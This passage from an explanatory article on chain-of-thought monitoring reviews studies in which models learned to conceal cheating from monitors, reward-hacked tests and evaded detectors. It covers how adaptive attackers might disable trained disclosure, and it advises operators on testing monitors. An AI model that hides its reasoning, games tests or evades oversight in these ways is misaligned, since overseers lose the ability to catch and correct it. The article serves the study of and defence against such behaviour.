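| Training | Cheating caught | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None after the model learned to conceal | 1.4% | 2.9% |
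| Information reward without the limit on outputs | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Longer traces alone don't explain the gain. When the researchers rewarded length instead, the traces became about as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. The version with the limit also had the highest share of solutions that really worked, at 48.6%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating in that version.

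The method can also recover some of the monitorability a model loses when developers save money by training it to reason more briefly. Such training lowered GPT-OSS-120B's average monitorability, as judged by another language model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of difficult science questions. The information reward recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the saving in tokens. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the saving. A developer therefore has to give up some of the saving to get more informative traces.

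Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, take a more direct approach. They build pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a medical finding, a suggested answer or an incentive to lie, and train the model to describe how the addition affected it. They tried three methods:

- In supervised training, a copy of the model gets extra guidance to explain the addition's role. The researchers filter its responses and train the original model to write similar ones without the guidance.
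- In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and earns rewards based on other models' judgements of its traces and answers.
- In on-policy distillation, the model also writes its own responses, but a copy with extra guidance provides the feedback.

All three generally improved monitorability on 12 kinds of task, but the improvement is difficult to measure. Fu and colleagues follow Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* in defining monitorability as how reliably a monitor can infer the property of interest from the trace. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. The usual score, which Bürger and colleagues used in the thyroid experiment, is the detection rate divided by *R*, the smallest share of the answers that the factor can have influenced.

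Fu and colleagues prove that this score is only an upper limit on the share of caused answers that the monitor detects, meaning answers the model would not have given without the factor. If *t* is the detection rate among all answers of the relevant kind, the true share lies between

max(0, (*t* + *R* − 1)/*R*) and min(1, *t*/*R*).

In the invented diagnosis example, *R* was 0.5 and 60% of the traces mentioned the laboratory value, which gave a perfect score of 1. The lower limit is 0.1/0.5, so the monitor may have detected only 20% of the diagnoses the value caused. The problem nearly disappears for a strong attack on an answer the model would rarely give by itself. For example, if *R* is 0.98 and the monitor detects half the cases, the limits are 49% and 51%.

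The limits differ enough that the choice between them can change whether a model appears to improve. After on-policy distillation, one small model's score on logic questions with a suggested answer rose by 12 points when Fu and colleagues used the upper limit and fell by 6 when they used the lower one.

None of these gains was tested against an outside attacker who adapts. Anwar and colleagues retrained the concealing model after it had learned to evade a monitor, but didn't give it a chance to adapt afterwards. An attacker might be able to switch off the trained habit of disclosure with a well-chosen instruction. The training would then help catch ordinary attacks, but evading the monitor would weaken an attack no more than before. More promisingly, Anwar and colleagues report that their training also made the model's answer depend more on its reasoning. If this were also true of the answer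 an attacker wants, changing the trace to hide the attack would be more likely to break it.

### Will the cost grow or shrink?

The hopeful view is that difficult attacks will keep needing written reasoning. In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot tested 11 models from six families by planting hints in the question. Models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but rarely did so when using the hint required a calculation. Longer reasoning also seems to make the trace harder to control, and developers can train models to reveal more.

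Even if all of this is true, hiding from detectors may weaken attacks less in future. As models come to need fewer written steps, a difficult attack can become a simple one with the same wording. Many profitable attacks are already simple. Companies that shorten traces for commercial reasons also remove information, even if nobody intends to hide anything, and Google's accident could go unnoticed at a company that doesn't look for it.

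The sceptical view is safer for short actions, where hiding from the detector may already do little to weaken the attack. The hopeful view is reasonable for attacks that need long planning or calculation, though nobody knows how quickly new models will reduce the number of such attacks.

Measuring the trend would require repeating the same adaptive attack on successive generations of a model, and no study has done this. The nearest substitute is Park and colleagues' comparison of model sizes, in which the largest model had the highest average evasion cost. But STAR missed far more of the adapted attacks on the two larger models, so a higher evasion cost can accompany worse protection.

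### What should an operator do?

A company that runs a monitor should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, including when it switches to a faster version or a shorter reasoning setting. To keep results comparable, it should give the attacker the same number of attempts and the same chance to adapt in each test. It should track the undetected-success rate across models, because the number of alarms can mislead. In Google's training run, for example, a monitor of the traces would have reported less cheating as cheating increased.

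The operator should also score the monitor separately on attacks that can be detected only from the reasoning. In Shiromani and Richter's experiment with edited reasoning, the monitor caught almost none of these attacks, which was not apparent from the overall catch rate.

Checking the agent's actions as well as its trace limits the damage when the trace looks innocent. It can't replace reading the trace, because OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that a monitor with access to the reasoning caught reward hacking much better than one with access only to actions and outputs. For consequential actions, a check can avoid relying on the model's explanation. Before an agent pays an invoice, for example, ordinary software can compare the account number with the supplier's record.

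Finally, whoever trains the model should keep penalties off the trace. Google cites its accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and OpenAI has committed to not putting direct training pressure on the traces of its frontier models. If a detector raises an alarm during training, the developer can still fix the test that the model learned to cheat on, instead of penalising the model for admitting it. Without penalties, a trace can still reveal what the model has learned to keep out of its answers, which is the advantage Korbak and colleagues describe.

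Rewarding disclosure also puts pressure on the trace, and a model could learn to write what a particular judge rewards. Anwar and colleagues' method reduces this risk by leaving the monitor out of training. A developer who trains with a monitor's verdicts should keep a different monitor for testing and check its results against evidence from outside the trace, such as whether the program passes hidden tests.
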